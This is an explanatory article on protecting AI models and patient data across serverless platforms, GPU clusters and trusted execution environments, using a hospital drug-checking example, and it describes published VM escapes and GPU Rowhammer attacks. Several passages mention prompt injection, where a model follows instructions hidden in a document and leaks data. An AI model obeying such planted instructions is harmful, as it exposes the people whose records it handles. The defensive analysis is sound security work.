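# Serverless computing, high-performance clusters and trusted execution environments for running AI securely

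## What is being protected, from whom, and the three ways of running it

Secure AI computing means running a model so that the people who own or maintain the machines, and anyone who breaks into them, cannot copy the model or read the data passing through it. This is needed because large models run on servers full of graphics processors (GPUs), and the organisation that runs those servers often owns neither the model nor the data. Three technologies shape how engineers protect both. Serverless platforms rent out computing power by the request. High-performance clusters link many servers to run very large jobs. Trusted execution environments (TEEs) isolate and encrypt a computation inside the processor, so that the software controlling the machine cannot read it.

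The example used throughout is a hospital that wants a language model to check patient records for dangerous combinations of drugs. The best model for the job belongs to a developer who keeps it secret, and it runs on servers owned by a third company, the operator. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design guide by a security company and an AI developer, describes the same three parties. The hospital wants to hide the records and the model's answers from the other two, and the developer wants to hide the model from the other two. The operator wants to assure both that it cannot see what they are hiding. This is difficult because the computation consists largely of multiplying the hospital's data by the numbers that make up the developer's model, and in practice a processor needs both in readable form. While the model runs, both are therefore readable in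 the memory of a machine that neither the hospital nor the developer controls.

### The assets and where they sit

The developer's chief asset is the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Whoever copies them can run the model without paying for the training, which *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) says costs billions of dollars. The hospital has more kinds of secret to protect. If the developer adapts the model to the hospital's archive, years of records become training data. In daily use, each prompt contains a patient's record, and the output can reveal as much as the prompt. For example, a warning about an HIV drug discloses the diagnosis.

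The hospital's least obvious asset is the KV cache. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it computes sets of numbers, called keys and values, that it uses to produce later tokens. The server stores these numbers to avoid computing them again. *Shadow in the Cache* (2025) points out that each entry corresponds to one token of the user's input, whereas the model's deeper states blend many tokens together. A thief who obtains the cache may therefore be able to rebuild the prompt word for word. Some services also move large caches out of the GPU, which creates more copies to guard.

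Each of these assets passes through three states. Data at rest is on a disk or other storage, data in transit is moving between systems, and data in use is in a processor or its memory while a program works on it. *Confidential computing*, Attoresi's briefing for the European Data Protection Supervisor, explains that security work has traditionally concentrated on the first two states, where encryption is well established. This leaves data in use as the remaining gap.

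| Asset | Whose secret | At rest | In transit | In use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Developer | Model file in storage | Copy from storage to server and on to the GPU | GPU memory |
| Training data | Hospital | Archive of records | Upload to the training servers | Memory of the training servers |
| Prompts | Hospital | Chat histories and logs | Request from the hospital | Server and GPU memory |
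| Outputs | Hospital | Saved answers and logs | Reply to the hospital | Server and GPU memory |
| KV cache | Hospital | Copies saved for reuse | Transfers between GPU, server and storage | GPU memory |

### Six adversaries

The hospital and the developer have to reckon with six adversaries, who differ mainly in what they control at the outset.

Another tenant is a customer whose work runs on the same physical server. In principle, each tenant can reach only its own share of the server. ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, warns in its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) that faulty isolation can still expose one tenant's data to another. Side channels, which leak information through by-products of a computation such as its timing, can do the same. A tenant that breaks out of its share may gain an administrator's powers.

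An outside intruder starts with no privileges on the machine and may not need any. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) describes attacks in which a model follows instructions hidden in a document and gives away data in its answers. A TEE does not prevent this, because the software is running as its makers intended. Other intruders break into the host (the physical server and the operator's software on it) and gain the same powers as the people who run it. The most capable intruders work for states. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes purpose-built facilities to keep them out, with one-way network links and software that does not change, but acknowledges that these constraints rule out most ordinary uses.

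The operator's administrators don't need to break in, because they create the virtual machine (a simulated computer) that runs the hospital's job. They can alter it before it starts and read its memory afterwards. Encrypting disks and network connections doesn't stop them from reading that memory. Computing inside TEEs is generally called confidential computing, and Forough and colleagues identify a malicious operator as the main adversary it is meant to defeat.

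Someone with physical access, such as a technician, a burglar or the operator itself, can tap the connections between processor and memory and, with enough skill, extract keys from the chip. ANSSI observes that sellers often present confidential computing as equivalent to running the work on the customer's own premises, while chip makers explicitly exclude physical attacks from what their products are meant to resist.

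The roles change if the hospital refuses to let records leave its building. The developer must then install the model on the hospital's servers, and the hospital becomes a customer that hosts the developer's weights. Gekker and colleagues expect confidential computing to make this kind of installation possible, along with installations at small internet provider sites where a fast response matters. For the developer, though, the hospital is now a difficult adversary, because it has administrators' rights, physical access and as much time as it likes.

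A state that can compel the operator may use a court order to make an honest company act like any of the insiders above. *private ai clouds are the future of inference*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that no subpoena can extract users' queries from a TEE-based cloud, since the provider has no access to them. The argument is sound as long as the TEE holds and the state can compel only the operator, but it is much weaker if the state can also pressure the chip maker. ANSSI says confidential computing cannot withstand attackers who can coerce suppliers, or a manufacturer that copies the private keys inside its own chips.

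### Serverless computing, clusters and TEEs

Serverless computing still uses servers, but the customer never manages them. Besozzi, Della Bartola and colleagues (2026), in *High-Performance Serverless Computing*, found no universally accepted definition in the research literature, but they did find agreement on three traits. The operator does all the provisioning and maintenance. The customer pays only for what it uses, sometimes by the fraction of a second. The platform automatically adds capacity as requests arrive and removes all of it when they stop. Amazon popularised the idea in 2014 with AWS Lambda, which runs short functions in response to events. Operators now rent out GPUs on similar terms. Google Cloud's *GPU support for services* describes NVIDIA GPUs with up to 96 GB of memory that customers need not reserve and that scale down to zero when idle. That would suit a hospital that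 checks prescriptions all day but has very few to check at night. However, the hospital would have no control over which machine handles a record.

A high-performance cluster is a group of servers joined by a fast interconnect so that they can work on one problem together. *AI Factories* (Garcia Lopez, Barcelona Pons and colleagues, 2025) contrasts clusters with ordinary clouds. Cluster users get direct access to the hardware. They submit a job to a queue, wait minutes or sometimes days, and then receive a fixed set of machines. This works well for training a model, which can occupy the machines for days, but badly for a doctor who needs an answer now. The developer in the example might use a cluster to adapt the model to the hospital's archive. Direct access makes the work faster, but the paper also links it to poor separation between users, which matters when the archive contains medical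 records.

A trusted execution environment (TEE) protects data in use. According to ANSSI, the processor fetches encrypted data from memory and decrypts it with a key specific to that workload, the workload computes on the readable data in isolation from other software, and the processor encrypts the result before writing it back to memory. Some TEEs cover part of a single program. Others cover a whole virtual machine, called a confidential virtual machine, and recent NVIDIA GPUs have a confidential mode that extends the protection to the GPU. The operator still decides when the machine runs and can switch it off, so a TEE cannot guarantee that the hospital's service stays available.

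Serverless platforms and clusters are two ways of organising and sharing machines, and an operator can add a TEE to either for protection. Attoresi notes that TEEs fit any processing infrastructure, from a local device to the cloud. The hospital therefore has four options to compare: a serverless platform or a cluster, each with or without TEEs. The distinction between platforms and clusters is also becoming less clear. Besozzi and colleagues reviewed 122 articles on serverless methods for heavy computation, and Garcia Lopez and colleagues want supercomputers to run both serverless and cluster software over a shared pool of GPUs. The four options are not equally mature. The guide by Pattern Labs and Anthropic treats each GPU as a separate device and leaves out the connections between GPUs, which a job that spans a cluster depends on.

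### Promises and measurements

A useful way to compare the combinations is to list what the hospital has to trust in each. Security engineers call this list the trusted computing base. The glossary entry *trusted computing base (TCB)* from NIST, the US standards institute, defines it as all the hardware, firmware (a device's built-in software) and other software that together enforce a security policy. *Confidential computing* (2025), from Switzerland's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), instead defines it as the components whose security nobody can prove or verify, and which users must therefore assume to be trustworthy. A fault in any one of them can undo the protection, so a shorter list is better.

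On an ordinary cloud server the list is long. It includes the processor, the host's firmware and operating system, and the hypervisor, which is the software that creates virtual machines and keeps them apart. It also includes everything inside the hospital's own virtual machine and, in effect, every administrator with access to the host. A TEE is meant to take the host's software and its administrators off the list. Cohere's *Security Model*, the documentation of an AI company's encrypted service, gives an idea of what remains in practice:

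- the processor, the NVIDIA GPU and the firmware of both
- an Intel service that checks the hardware's reports
- the process that builds the virtual machine, the programs inside it and the policy that governs them
- the customer's own computer

Cohere does not include itself, the cloud provider or the network among the parties customers must trust. Much of the trust customers placed in the operator has moved to the chip maker. Cohere acknowledges that some low-level components from the chip maker and the cloud platform are closed source, so customers cannot inspect them.

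A TEE also changes how the hospital comes to trust the system. An ordinary cloud customer relies on the operator's assurances, perhaps backed by certificates and outside audits, but the NCSC notes that customers usually cannot check the machine directly. If an administrator quietly copied the records, the service would look the same to the hospital. A TEE lets the hospital check the software through a procedure called attestation. The processor computes a hash of the software it loads, a short fingerprint that changes if the software changes, and signs a report containing this measurement. The hospital's computer compares the fingerprint with the one it expects and sends the records only if the two match.

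A matching fingerprint shows which program is running, but that program may still be harmful. Somebody has to read the source code and confirm that it produces that fingerprint. Pattern Labs and Anthropic show how easily this goes wrong when one party builds the program alone. If the developer builds it, the hospital cannot rule out a hidden function that leaks records, and if the operator builds it, the developer has the same worry about the weights. One remedy is to let all three parties inspect the code and to use a build process that each can repeat with an identical result.

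ANSSI and Cohere disagree on how much of this a customer can check. ANSSI says users can never meaningfully attest a ready-made "confidential service", because the provider controls it and shares it among customers, and advises them to treat it with the same caution as an ordinary service. Cohere says its customers can verify its service because the code is open, each customer has dedicated machines, and the customer's software checks the attestation result before it sends anything. That design answers much of ANSSI's objection, but the firmware is still closed. More broadly, ANSSI advises using TEEs as an extra layer of defence and never relying on them against an operator one believes to be hostile.

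### Why homomorphic encryption is not yet an alternative

Homomorphic encryption would let the hospital keep its records secret without trusting the operator's hardware. The hospital encrypts the records, the server computes on them without decrypting them, and only the hospital can decrypt the answer. The NCSC expects this to be the long-term solution, but in 2025 it judged current methods too inefficient for general use. Researchers have since made quick progress. *SoK* (Al Badawi, Alexandru and colleagues, 2026) counts 20 systems that run language models of up to 8 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) in this way. It estimates that encrypted computation is still roughly ten thousand times slower than ordinary computation.

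Part of the reason is that CKKS, the encryption scheme these systems use, allows only a limited number of successive multiplications on a ciphertext. The server must then refresh it with a slow operation called bootstrapping, and a language model needs a great many refreshes. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Llama-3-8B took 94.5 seconds on one NVIDIA H100 GPU, and 25.3 seconds on eight, to process a prompt with 128 encrypted tokens, which is less than a page of text. These times don't include generating any new text.

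Encrypting only part of the input makes text generation faster. In *Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML*, Park, Park and colleagues encrypted only the last 128 tokens of the input and left the earlier conversation readable. On eight consumer GPUs, the first token took 15 seconds and each later token took one second. They call encrypting the entire pipeline impractical. The system in *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* (2026) keeps every step of text generation encrypted and needs 544 seconds per step for GPT-2 small, a tiny model from 2019. For Llama-3-8B, bootstrapping alone is projected to take about 26 minutes per step.

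The largest models have hundreds of billions of parameters or more, far more than any model in these experiments. Greater speed would not solve the developer's half of the problem either. The system that You and colleagues built encrypts the user's input but handles the weights as unencrypted constants, so an operator running it could still copy the model.

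## How serverless platforms separate customers who share machines and GPUs

A serverless platform is cheap to run because many customers share each server. When one customer's program is idle, the operator sells its processor time to another. In *Firecracker*, Agache, Brooker and colleagues (2020) describe how Amazon rebuilt the isolation of its AWS Lambda service, and calculate that a server with 1 TB of memory has room for 8,000 of the smallest Lambda functions. If the hospital runs part of its drug check on such a platform, its program may share a server with thousands of programs written by strangers, and the safety of its records depends on the barrier between them.

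### The life of a request

Suppose a doctor enters a prescription and the hospital's software sends it to a function on Lambda. A frontend server authenticates the sender, checks that the sender may call this function and loads the function's settings. The server then needs a slot, an environment that already contains the hospital's code. A router called the worker manager tracks the slots and sends requests for the same function to as few machines as possible, since those machines already have the code loaded.

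If a slot is free, the frontend passes the request straight to it, which is called a warm start. If none is free, the platform must create one, and the delay is called a cold start. A placement service picks a machine, usually in less than 20 milliseconds, and tries to spread the load evenly. The machine then prepares a microVM, a stripped-down virtual machine with its own kernel (the core of an operating system, which controls memory, files and devices).

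A microVM boots in under 125 milliseconds, but Amazon found even that too slow when a user is waiting, so each machine keeps a few booted in advance. Agache and colleagues calculate the number of spares with Little's law, from queueing theory, by multiplying the rate at which the machine creates microVMs by the time each takes to create. A machine that creates eight per second, at 0.125 seconds each, needs only one spare.

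Inside the microVM, a small control program passes the prescription to the hospital's code, and the answer returns by the same route. The slot then becomes idle, and the next request for the same function can reuse it. An idle slot uses no processor time but still takes up memory, which accounts for roughly 40% of the cost of a typical server. The platform removes slots that stay idle and replaces every slot within 12 hours.

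Data can persist from one request to the next because Lambda reuses both the microVM and the running program inside it. Agache and colleagues illustrate this with a short function that returns a counter and adds one to it, so each caller receives a higher number than the last. A variable holding a patient's record, an open database connection or a temporary file would persist in the same way. A programming mistake could therefore list one patient's drugs in an answer about another. An intruder who took over the function during one request could also wait there for later ones.

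Lambda limits who can be harmed by such leftovers. Each slot serves only one customer's function, one request at a time, so the data stay with the hospital unless the barrier around the slot fails. Some newer services keep data deliberately. The website of Firecracker, the software behind Lambda's microVMs, advertises a version for AI agents that preserves memory and disk contents for up to eight hours and suspends itself when idle. If the hospital used such a service, it would have to decide for itself what to delete between patients.

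Language models make cold starts much slower, because the platform must also load the weights. A model with 8 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 16 GB. Loading it at 2 GB per second takes eight seconds. A hospital that wants quick answers will therefore pay to keep a copy running, and that copy may handle requests for days. The longer it runs, the more patients' data, including their KV caches, will pass through the same GPU memory.

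### Containers, gVisor and microVMs

A program makes system calls to have the kernel do things such as open a file or send data. A bug in the code that handles one of these calls can give an attacker control of the whole machine. Containers, gVisor and microVMs differ mainly in how much of the host's kernel a tenant's program can reach.

A container packages a program with the files it needs and runs it directly on the host's kernel. Linux gives the container its own view of files, processes and networks, caps its use of memory and processor time, and can block some system calls. According to Agache and colleagues, blocking system calls matters most for security but is hard to get right. A trivial program needs 15 different system calls, whereas a typical installation of Ubuntu Linux needs 224, plus 52 commands for controlling devices. A filter loose enough to avoid breaking customers' software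 leaves much of the kernel open to attack.

gVisor, which Google developed, places a substitute kernel between the container and the host. Google Cloud's *GKE Sandbox*, part of the manual for the company's container service, describes it as a reimplementation of the Linux interface that runs without special privileges. It intercepts the container's system calls and handles most of them itself, so few reach the host. An attacker must first break gVisor and then find a flaw in the narrow part of the host's kernel that gVisor uses. The drawback is that gVisor supports only some of Linux's system calls. Google recommends microVMs for programs that need the full kernel or make a great many small calls.

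A microVM gives each tenant a complete Linux kernel, which the platform treats as hostile. A tenant who compromises that kernel gains control only of their own virtual machine. Tenants still share the layer below it. On Lambda, this layer consists of KVM (the part of the host's kernel that runs virtual machines with help from the processor) and the host's code for disks and networks. Firecracker sits between the guest and host kernels and emulates the few devices that a microVM needs.

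Amazon's engineers kept this shared layer small by leaving out features. Firecracker had about 50,000 lines of code in 2020, while QEMU, the program that usually does its job, has more than 1.4 million and imitates over 40 devices. Each microVM also gets its own Firecracker process, which a companion program called the jailer confines to 24 system calls and 30 device commands. AWS's security bulletin *CVE-2026-1386* (2026) describes the jailer as a second line of defence in case someone escapes from the microVM, but also reports a flaw in the jailer that could let an attacker overwrite files on the host.

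| Barrier | What the tenant's program calls | What tenants still share | GPU support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary container | The host's kernel, except for blocked calls | The whole host kernel and the processor | Yes |
| gVisor | gVisor's substitute kernel | A narrower part of the host kernel, and the processor | Certain NVIDIA models |
| Firecracker microVM | The tenant's own kernel | KVM, the host's disk and network code, and the processor | None in the documented design |

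Whether microVMs are fast enough for serverless work depends on the product, although they used to be thought too slow. Firecracker adds less than 5 MB of memory per microVM. Google's microVMs use different software and need 130 MB each. They take one to two seconds to start, compared with less than 200 milliseconds for gVisor.

All three barriers leave tenants on the same processor, which exposes them to side-channel attacks. Agache and colleagues conclude that no single layer can stop all of these attacks. On Lambda, Amazon turns off the feature that lets two programs run on one processor core at the same time, and it doesn't merge identical memory pages from different tenants. Google disables the same core-sharing feature by default for sandboxes on Intel processors but not on AMD processors. For gVisor, it also uses a Linux scheduling feature that controls which programs may share a core.

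### Escapes from virtual machines in 2026

A virtual machine exposes less of the host than the other two barriers do, but several researchers broke out of one in 2026. iTnews' *Researchers turn PwnEscape Linux flaw into Firecracker breakout* reports that Paulos Yibelo, of the security company pwn.ai, took control of a host from inside a Firecracker microVM. The flaw, disclosed in October, was in the host's network code, which processes the packets that a virtual machine sends, and not in Firecracker or KVM. This code is part of what tenants still share when each has its own kernel.

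Yibelo made the attack easier by running Firecracker with full administrator's rights and without the jailer, which is not how its makers intend customers to run it. AWS said the flaw did not affect Lambda or Fargate, its serverless container service. But Clubic's *Alerte maximale dans le cloud* reports that Vercel, a hosting company that had offered $1 million in rewards for breaking its isolation, confirmed a leak of host memory on its production machines, although the researchers took full control only of machines in their own laboratory.

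The cost of finding the flaw may matter more than the flaw itself. Yibelo's team found it in three days with an OpenAI model that cost less than $700 to run, while people directed the search and checked the results. Operators can search their own systems just as cheaply, but they have to patch every flaw because an attacker needs only one that is still open.

Two other escapes depended on nested virtualisation, running one virtual machine inside another. SC Media's *Linux bug dormant for 16 years can cause a VM escape* describes Januscape, a bug that had been in KVM since 2010. Nested virtual machines use the faulty code, although most virtual machines never do. TecAdmin's *CVE-2026-99312 KVM Escape & NoisyTCP CVE-2026-99288* covers a different bug on AMD servers. Researchers used that bug to read about 127 GB of memory on a host belonging to the cloud company DigitalOcean. Linux developers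 released a fix for it in November.

Not all platforms need nested virtualisation. Google's microVMs run only on machines that have it enabled, while Lambda's run directly on physical servers, at least in the design that Agache and colleagues describe. This doesn't show that Google's service was vulnerable, because that depends on the underlying hypervisor and how quickly Google patched it. But the hospital should ask what a product's microVMs run on, because the term "microVM" alone doesn't specify this.

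### Why GPUs weaken these barriers

A program controls a GPU through a driver, a large, complex piece of software that normally runs inside the host's kernel. A container with access to the GPU can send commands to that driver, so every tenant on the machine can reach the same privileged code. gVisor also has to let GPU commands through, so Google warns that it doesn't protect against all flaws in NVIDIA's driver, although it still protects the rest of the kernel.

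Firecracker's designers avoided the problem by leaving GPUs out. They started from a Google program, removed its GPU support and built no support for PCI, the standard connection between a server and its GPUs. Firecracker's site still presents having only five emulated devices as a security feature. The release notes in *github firecracker-microvm/firecracker v1.13.0* announce optional PCI support, but only as another way to connect Firecracker's virtual devices. This is not GPU passthrough, which gives a virtual machine direct control of a physical GPU.

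The PCI option was a small addition, but it created a new weakness, which Anthropic found. AWS (2026) reported the flaw and advised customers who could not upgrade to switch the option off. Google's microVMs also exclude GPUs, along with TPUs, Google's own AI chips. On these products, the hospital cannot have both the strongest barrier and a GPU to run its model.

Other virtual machines do support passthrough. NVIDIA's *Virtual GPU Software User Guide* explains that the whole GPU then belongs to one virtual machine, and only the driver inside that machine uses it. This largely restores the barrier, because a tenant who exploits a flaw in the driver takes over a kernel that was already theirs. However, a GPU can read and write a server's memory without going through the processor, so the host needs hardware called an IOMMU (input-output memory management unit) to restrict the GPU to its own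 virtual machine's memory.

Passthrough also fits badly with paying by the request. Unikraft, a cloud software company, says in *Release 12 “Thebe” is here* that a GPU stays assigned to a virtual machine until the customer deletes the machine, even when it isn't running. Nobody else could use the hospital's GPU during its quiet nights, which is why operators look for ways to share GPUs.

### Four ways to allocate a GPU

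An operator can give a tenant a whole GPU or choose among three methods of sharing, which separate different things.

With time-slicing, programs take turns using the whole GPU. Each program has its own memory addresses, so it cannot normally read another's data. But no program has a reserved share of memory, so one can use it all, and a serious error in one can crash the others. Google tells customers not to use GPU time-sharing with its sandboxed containers because the GPU doesn't fully isolate the containers from one another.

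NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service (MPS) lets several programs use one GPU at the same time, which is efficient when each is too small to use all of it. On modern GPUs the programs have separate memory addresses, but they still compete for cache and memory bandwidth, and a fatal error in one can stop the others. NVIDIA designed MPS for programs that cooperate, such as the parts of one scientific job. It would suit a hospital running several small models of its own, but not customers who distrust each other.

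Multi-Instance GPU (MIG), which NVIDIA introduced with its A100 chip in 2020, splits a GPU's hardware into as many as seven instances, each with its own computing units, section of cache and portion of memory. An error in one instance should not stop the others. The instances still share some parts, including the physical chip, its power supply and its connection to the server. Tenants that run in containers also share the driver.

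| Method | Computing units | Memory | Effect of a serious error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole GPU | One tenant only | One tenant only | Stays with that tenant |
| Time-slicing | Tenants take turns | Separate addresses, no reserved share | Can spread to other tenants |
| MPS | Tenants run at the same time | Separate addresses, shared cache and bandwidth | Can spread to other tenants |
| MIG | Fixed share for each tenant | Fixed share for each tenant | Stays within the instance |

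None of these methods changes where the driver runs. If an operator gives two tenants separate MIG instances but runs them in ordinary containers, their data is separated inside the GPU, but they still share the host's kernel. Virtual machines can solve this, and NVIDIA sells software that lets several of them share one GPU. For medical records, passing a whole GPU through to one virtual machine is the simplest arrangement to reason about, followed by combining MIG with virtual machines.

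The operator must also clear the GPU between tenants. On certain GPUs from AMD, Apple and Qualcomm, a flaw called LeftoverLocals let one program read data that another had left in a small, fast area of memory on the chip. Researchers at the security company Trail of Bits, which disclosed the flaw in January 2024, used this data to reconstruct a language model's answers to another user. NVIDIA's GPUs did not have the flaw.

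### NVIDIAScape

In July 2025, NVIDIA fixed CVE-2025-23266, a flaw that let a container take over its host. The flaw has a severity score of 9.0 out of 10. The security company Wiz, which found it, traces it in *NVIDIAScape* to the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, which connects containers to the GPU. Many cloud companies use the toolkit in their AI services.

The barrier failed while the platform was still setting up the container. The toolkit runs a helper program on the host, with administrator rights, to prepare the GPU for each new container. This helper accepted settings from the container's own files, so a customer could use it to take control of the machine. Filtering the container's system calls would not have helped, because the helper ran outside the container.

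Wiz says an attacker on a shared server could then have stolen or altered the data and models of every other customer on it, including the hospital's prompts and the developer's weights. Wiz demonstrated the takeover on its own test machine and reports no criminal use. The flaw affected all versions of the toolkit up to 1.17.7, and Wiz had found a similar one in it the year before. Wiz had also used similar escapes to reach customers' data at two AI hosting services, Replicate and DigitalOcean.

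Wiz sells cloud security, so it has an interest in making such flaws sound alarming, but its advice is good. It recommends that platforms not rely on containers alone to separate customers, and that they add at least one strong barrier, such as virtualisation. If a customer has a virtual machine with its own GPU, the toolkit would run inside that virtual machine, and a customer who exploited it would not reach the host.

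### Attacks on GPU memory

Three attacks published in April 2026 used an effect called Rowhammer to bypass the separation inside the GPU's memory. Memory chips store bits as electrical charges in rows of cells, and reading some rows very rapidly can disturb neighbouring cells enough to flip a bit. The attacker never writes to those cells, so the usual access checks do not apply.

The researchers aimed the bit flips at the GPU's page tables, which record where each program's data are stored. By corrupting a record, a program without special rights could read and change everything in the GPU's memory. The attacks then went on to the host in different ways.

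Schneier (2026), in *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips*, summarises GDDRHammer and GeForge, two attacks developed independently by separate teams. Both use the GPU's direct access to the server's memory to take control of the host, and both work only if the IOMMU is off, as it is by default on many machines. The teams demonstrated them on two NVIDIA Ampere cards. GeForge flipped 1,171 bits on the consumer RTX 3060 and 202 on the workstation RTX 6000.

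GPUBreach works even with the IOMMU on because it exploits previously unknown flaws in NVIDIA's driver, according to the University of Toronto's *U of T researchers discover graphics card vulnerability*. The IOMMU still keeps the GPU within its permitted region of the server's memory, but the driver relies on data in that region, which the attacker can corrupt. On an RTX A6000 workstation card, the takeover took less than 20 seconds. The researchers also confirmed the driver flaw on other NVIDIA GPUs, but this alone does not show that those GPUs' memory can be attacked.

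The Toronto team showed that an attacker could do harm without reaching the host. They stole cryptographic keys while another program was using them on the GPU. They also changed one instruction in a widely used NVIDIA library, which cut the accuracy of image-recognition models from as much as 80% to about zero without noticeably slowing them. For the hospital, this could be worse than a leak, because a sabotaged drug checker would miss dangerous combinations while still answering at its normal speed.

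Error-correcting code (ECC) memory helps by storing extra bits that let the hardware repair one flipped bit in a block of data and detect two. In July 2025, NVIDIA recommended switching it on after the same team's earlier attack, GPUHammer. However, BleepingComputer's *New GPUBreach attack enables system takeover via GPU rowhammer* notes that ECC is unreliable when more than two bits flip at once, and that consumer cards without it have no defence against GPUBreach. An operator should use both ECC and the IOMMU, since ECC makes it harder to corrupt the GPU's memory and the IOMMU limits what a corrupted GPU can reach.

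All three attacks targeted GDDR6, the type of memory in many workstation and consumer cards. The largest language models usually run on data-centre GPUs such as the A100 and H100, which use high-bandwidth memory (HBM) instead. In the GPUHammer experiments of 2025, the Toronto researchers saw no flipped bits on an A100. This is mildly reassuring, but it does not prove that HBM is safe, because chips vary and researchers at ETH Zurich had already flipped bits in HBM chips attached to a different kind of processor. A hospital running a small model on a cheaper GDDR6 card has more immediate reason to worry, especially if the operator lets other customers use the same card.

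### Functions with too many permissions

A function can also leak data when every barrier around it works as designed. Each function has an identity that determines which databases, files and other services it may use. The hospital's drug check needs to read only one patient's prescriptions, but a developer might let it read the entire archive because broad permission is easier to set up and causes no visible problems. An attacker who tricks the function, perhaps with instructions hidden in a document, can then read the archive too. A microVM doesn't prevent this, because the function is allowed to request those records.

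Articles on serverless security often claim that 98% of functions have excess permissions. The figure comes from Protego Labs, a company that sold serverless security tools and in 2018 rated 98% of the functions it had scanned as being at risk. That rating covered any weakness the company's scanner looked for, not only excess permissions, and the functions were not a random sample. The figure is therefore poor evidence of how common excess permissions were in 2018, let alone today.

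Stronger isolation can come with looser permissions. In Google's container service, programs inside a microVM can reach the server's metadata service unless the customer blocks it with a network rule, while programs inside gVisor cannot reach it at all. The metadata service may reveal details of the project. Google also notes that a sandboxed program may be able to reach databases and other services outside the sandbox, and that the customer must secure those services separately. The hospital should give each function access only to the records it needs, whichever barrier the platform uses.

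### Short lives, central patching and trust in the operator

Serverless platforms have security advantages. Lambda replaces each slot within 12 hours, so an intruder cannot stay in one indefinitely. Agache and colleagues explain that Amazon patches a server by shutting it down and starting it again from a new image, because updating programs one by one across a large fleet leaves the machines in slightly different states. Amazon then checks that the patch has reached every server. Multi-tenant supercomputers are harder to refresh this way because their jobs can run for days.

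Customers of managed services can get security fixes without doing anything. When researchers found several flaws in containerd, a program that runs containers, AWS announced in *Issue with containerd CRI Plugin* that it was patching its managed services. Customers who ran containerd on their own rented machines had to upgrade it themselves. A hospital with a small IT department could easily miss such a notice.

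Customers who patch their own servers can sometimes get a fix sooner than those who leave it to the provider. In May 2026, AWS (2026) published its timetable for fixing a set of flaws in the Linux kernel. It promised new images by 19 May for customers who manage their own container servers, and patched versions of Fargate in all regions by 25 May. A customer who installed the new image immediately could have been protected six days earlier than one who relied on Fargate. Few organisations patch that promptly, so most are probably better off with the slower, automatic fix.

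None of these measures protects the hospital from the operator's own administrators. Amazon's frontend and the control software on each host also handle every request before it reaches the microVM. Standard Linux administration tools work on Firecracker hosts, which Agache and colleagues consider an advantage for testing and repairs. They add that Amazon does not routinely give its staff access to production hosts. This rule is sensible, but Amazon itself sets and enforces it. Some researchers run serverless functions inside TEEs to remove this dependence on the operator, although the functions then start more slowly.

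## How high-performance clusters are secured

Suppose the hospital and the developer rent time on a national supercomputer, shared with universities and companies, to adapt the model to the hospital's archive. Amazon built Lambda on the assumption that any customer might attack another, but academic centres usually know their users and trust them to some degree, so they put weaker barriers between them. *High-Performance Computing Security Architecture, Threat Analysis, and Security Posture* (Guo, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2024), NIST guide SP 800-223, notes that often only file permissions and the operating system's own checks separate one user from another.

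### The path of a training job

An engineer prepares the job on a login node, a server that users reach from outside the cluster. The engineer connects to it with SSH, the standard program for controlling a remote computer. Many other people use the same login node and may be able to see the commands the engineer types, so the engineer should never put a password or a patient's name in a command. Other users may also be able to connect to any network port the engineer's software opens.

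The archive usually enters the cluster through a separate data transfer node shared with other projects. Many centres don't put an ordinary firewall in front of these nodes because inspecting every packet would slow large uploads.

Next, the engineer submits the job to a batch scheduler, such as the widely used Slurm, and specifies how many nodes it needs and for how long. The scheduler queues the job and starts it when enough nodes are free. *Placing the Control Plane* (Wright, Day and colleagues, 2026) reports that jobs on Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol, England, can run for at most 24 hours. A longer training run has to save its progress and queue again.

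Every user can send requests to the scheduler, which needs special privileges because it starts jobs on everyone's behalf. An intruder who took it over could gain those privileges. Slurm also has a web interface through which other software can submit jobs. *Building the Palmetto API* (2026), from Clemson University, repeats a warning in Slurm's documentation that centres should put this interface behind a proxy rather than expose it directly to an untrusted network.

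The scheduler then starts the training program on the compute nodes. Some clusters run several users' jobs on one node, while others give each job whole nodes. *Dalek* (2025) describes a research cluster that rejects SSH logins from anyone who has not reserved the node and closes a user's sessions when the reservation ends.

Even when a node is reserved for one job, other users run jobs on it before and after. Data from the hospital's job could remain in the node's memory or GPUs, or on its local disk. Traditional clusters clear the local working space after each job, but Dalek keeps it for the user's convenience, even when administrators reinstall the node. If the training program had copied records there to read them faster, they would remain when another user's job started.

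Throughout the run, the program reads records from a parallel file system, which spreads files over many servers so that thousands of nodes can read them at once. The program also saves checkpoints, copies of the partly trained weights from which it can resume after a crash. Other projects store their files on the same system. In most clusters, the file servers rely on each compute node's operating system to control who may open which file. Guo and colleagues warn that someone who connects a rogue machine to the file system gains complete control of all its data.

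The finished weights are on the same file system, and the engineer copies them out through the transfer node. Centres often don't back up users' files, so the engineer should copy the weights promptly and then delete the archive. A model can memorise parts of its training data, so the hospital needs to protect the adapted weights as carefully as the records.

### Why speed shapes security

In large training runs, the GPUs usually exchange results after every step, and the fast ones wait for the slowest. A security program that slows one node can therefore delay the whole job. According to Guo and colleagues, users may value security only as long as it doesn't noticeably slow their research, and most centres spend their money on performance, leaving little for security tools.

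Jobs on high-performance clusters usually run directly on a node's operating system, without a virtual machine. *Design and Operation of a Federated GPU Cluster for Digital Humanities* (2026) describes an Austrian cluster where a job submitted from the command line runs on the host unless the user asks for a container. The cluster's designers accept this because they consider it "semi-trusted", and they offer virtual machines to projects that need stronger isolation. On a node without virtualisation, a flaw in the kernel can give a user control of the whole machine. Depending on how the centre has configured the cluster, that user may then have administrator's rights on every other node too.

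Fast networks bypass some of the remaining checks. Normally, a program sends data through the operating system, which applies its firewall rules and passes the data to the network card. With remote direct memory access (RDMA), the program registers a region of its memory with the network card in advance. Another machine's card can then read or write that region without going through the operating system on either side. This avoids copying and waiting, so clusters use it to move data between GPUs on different nodes.

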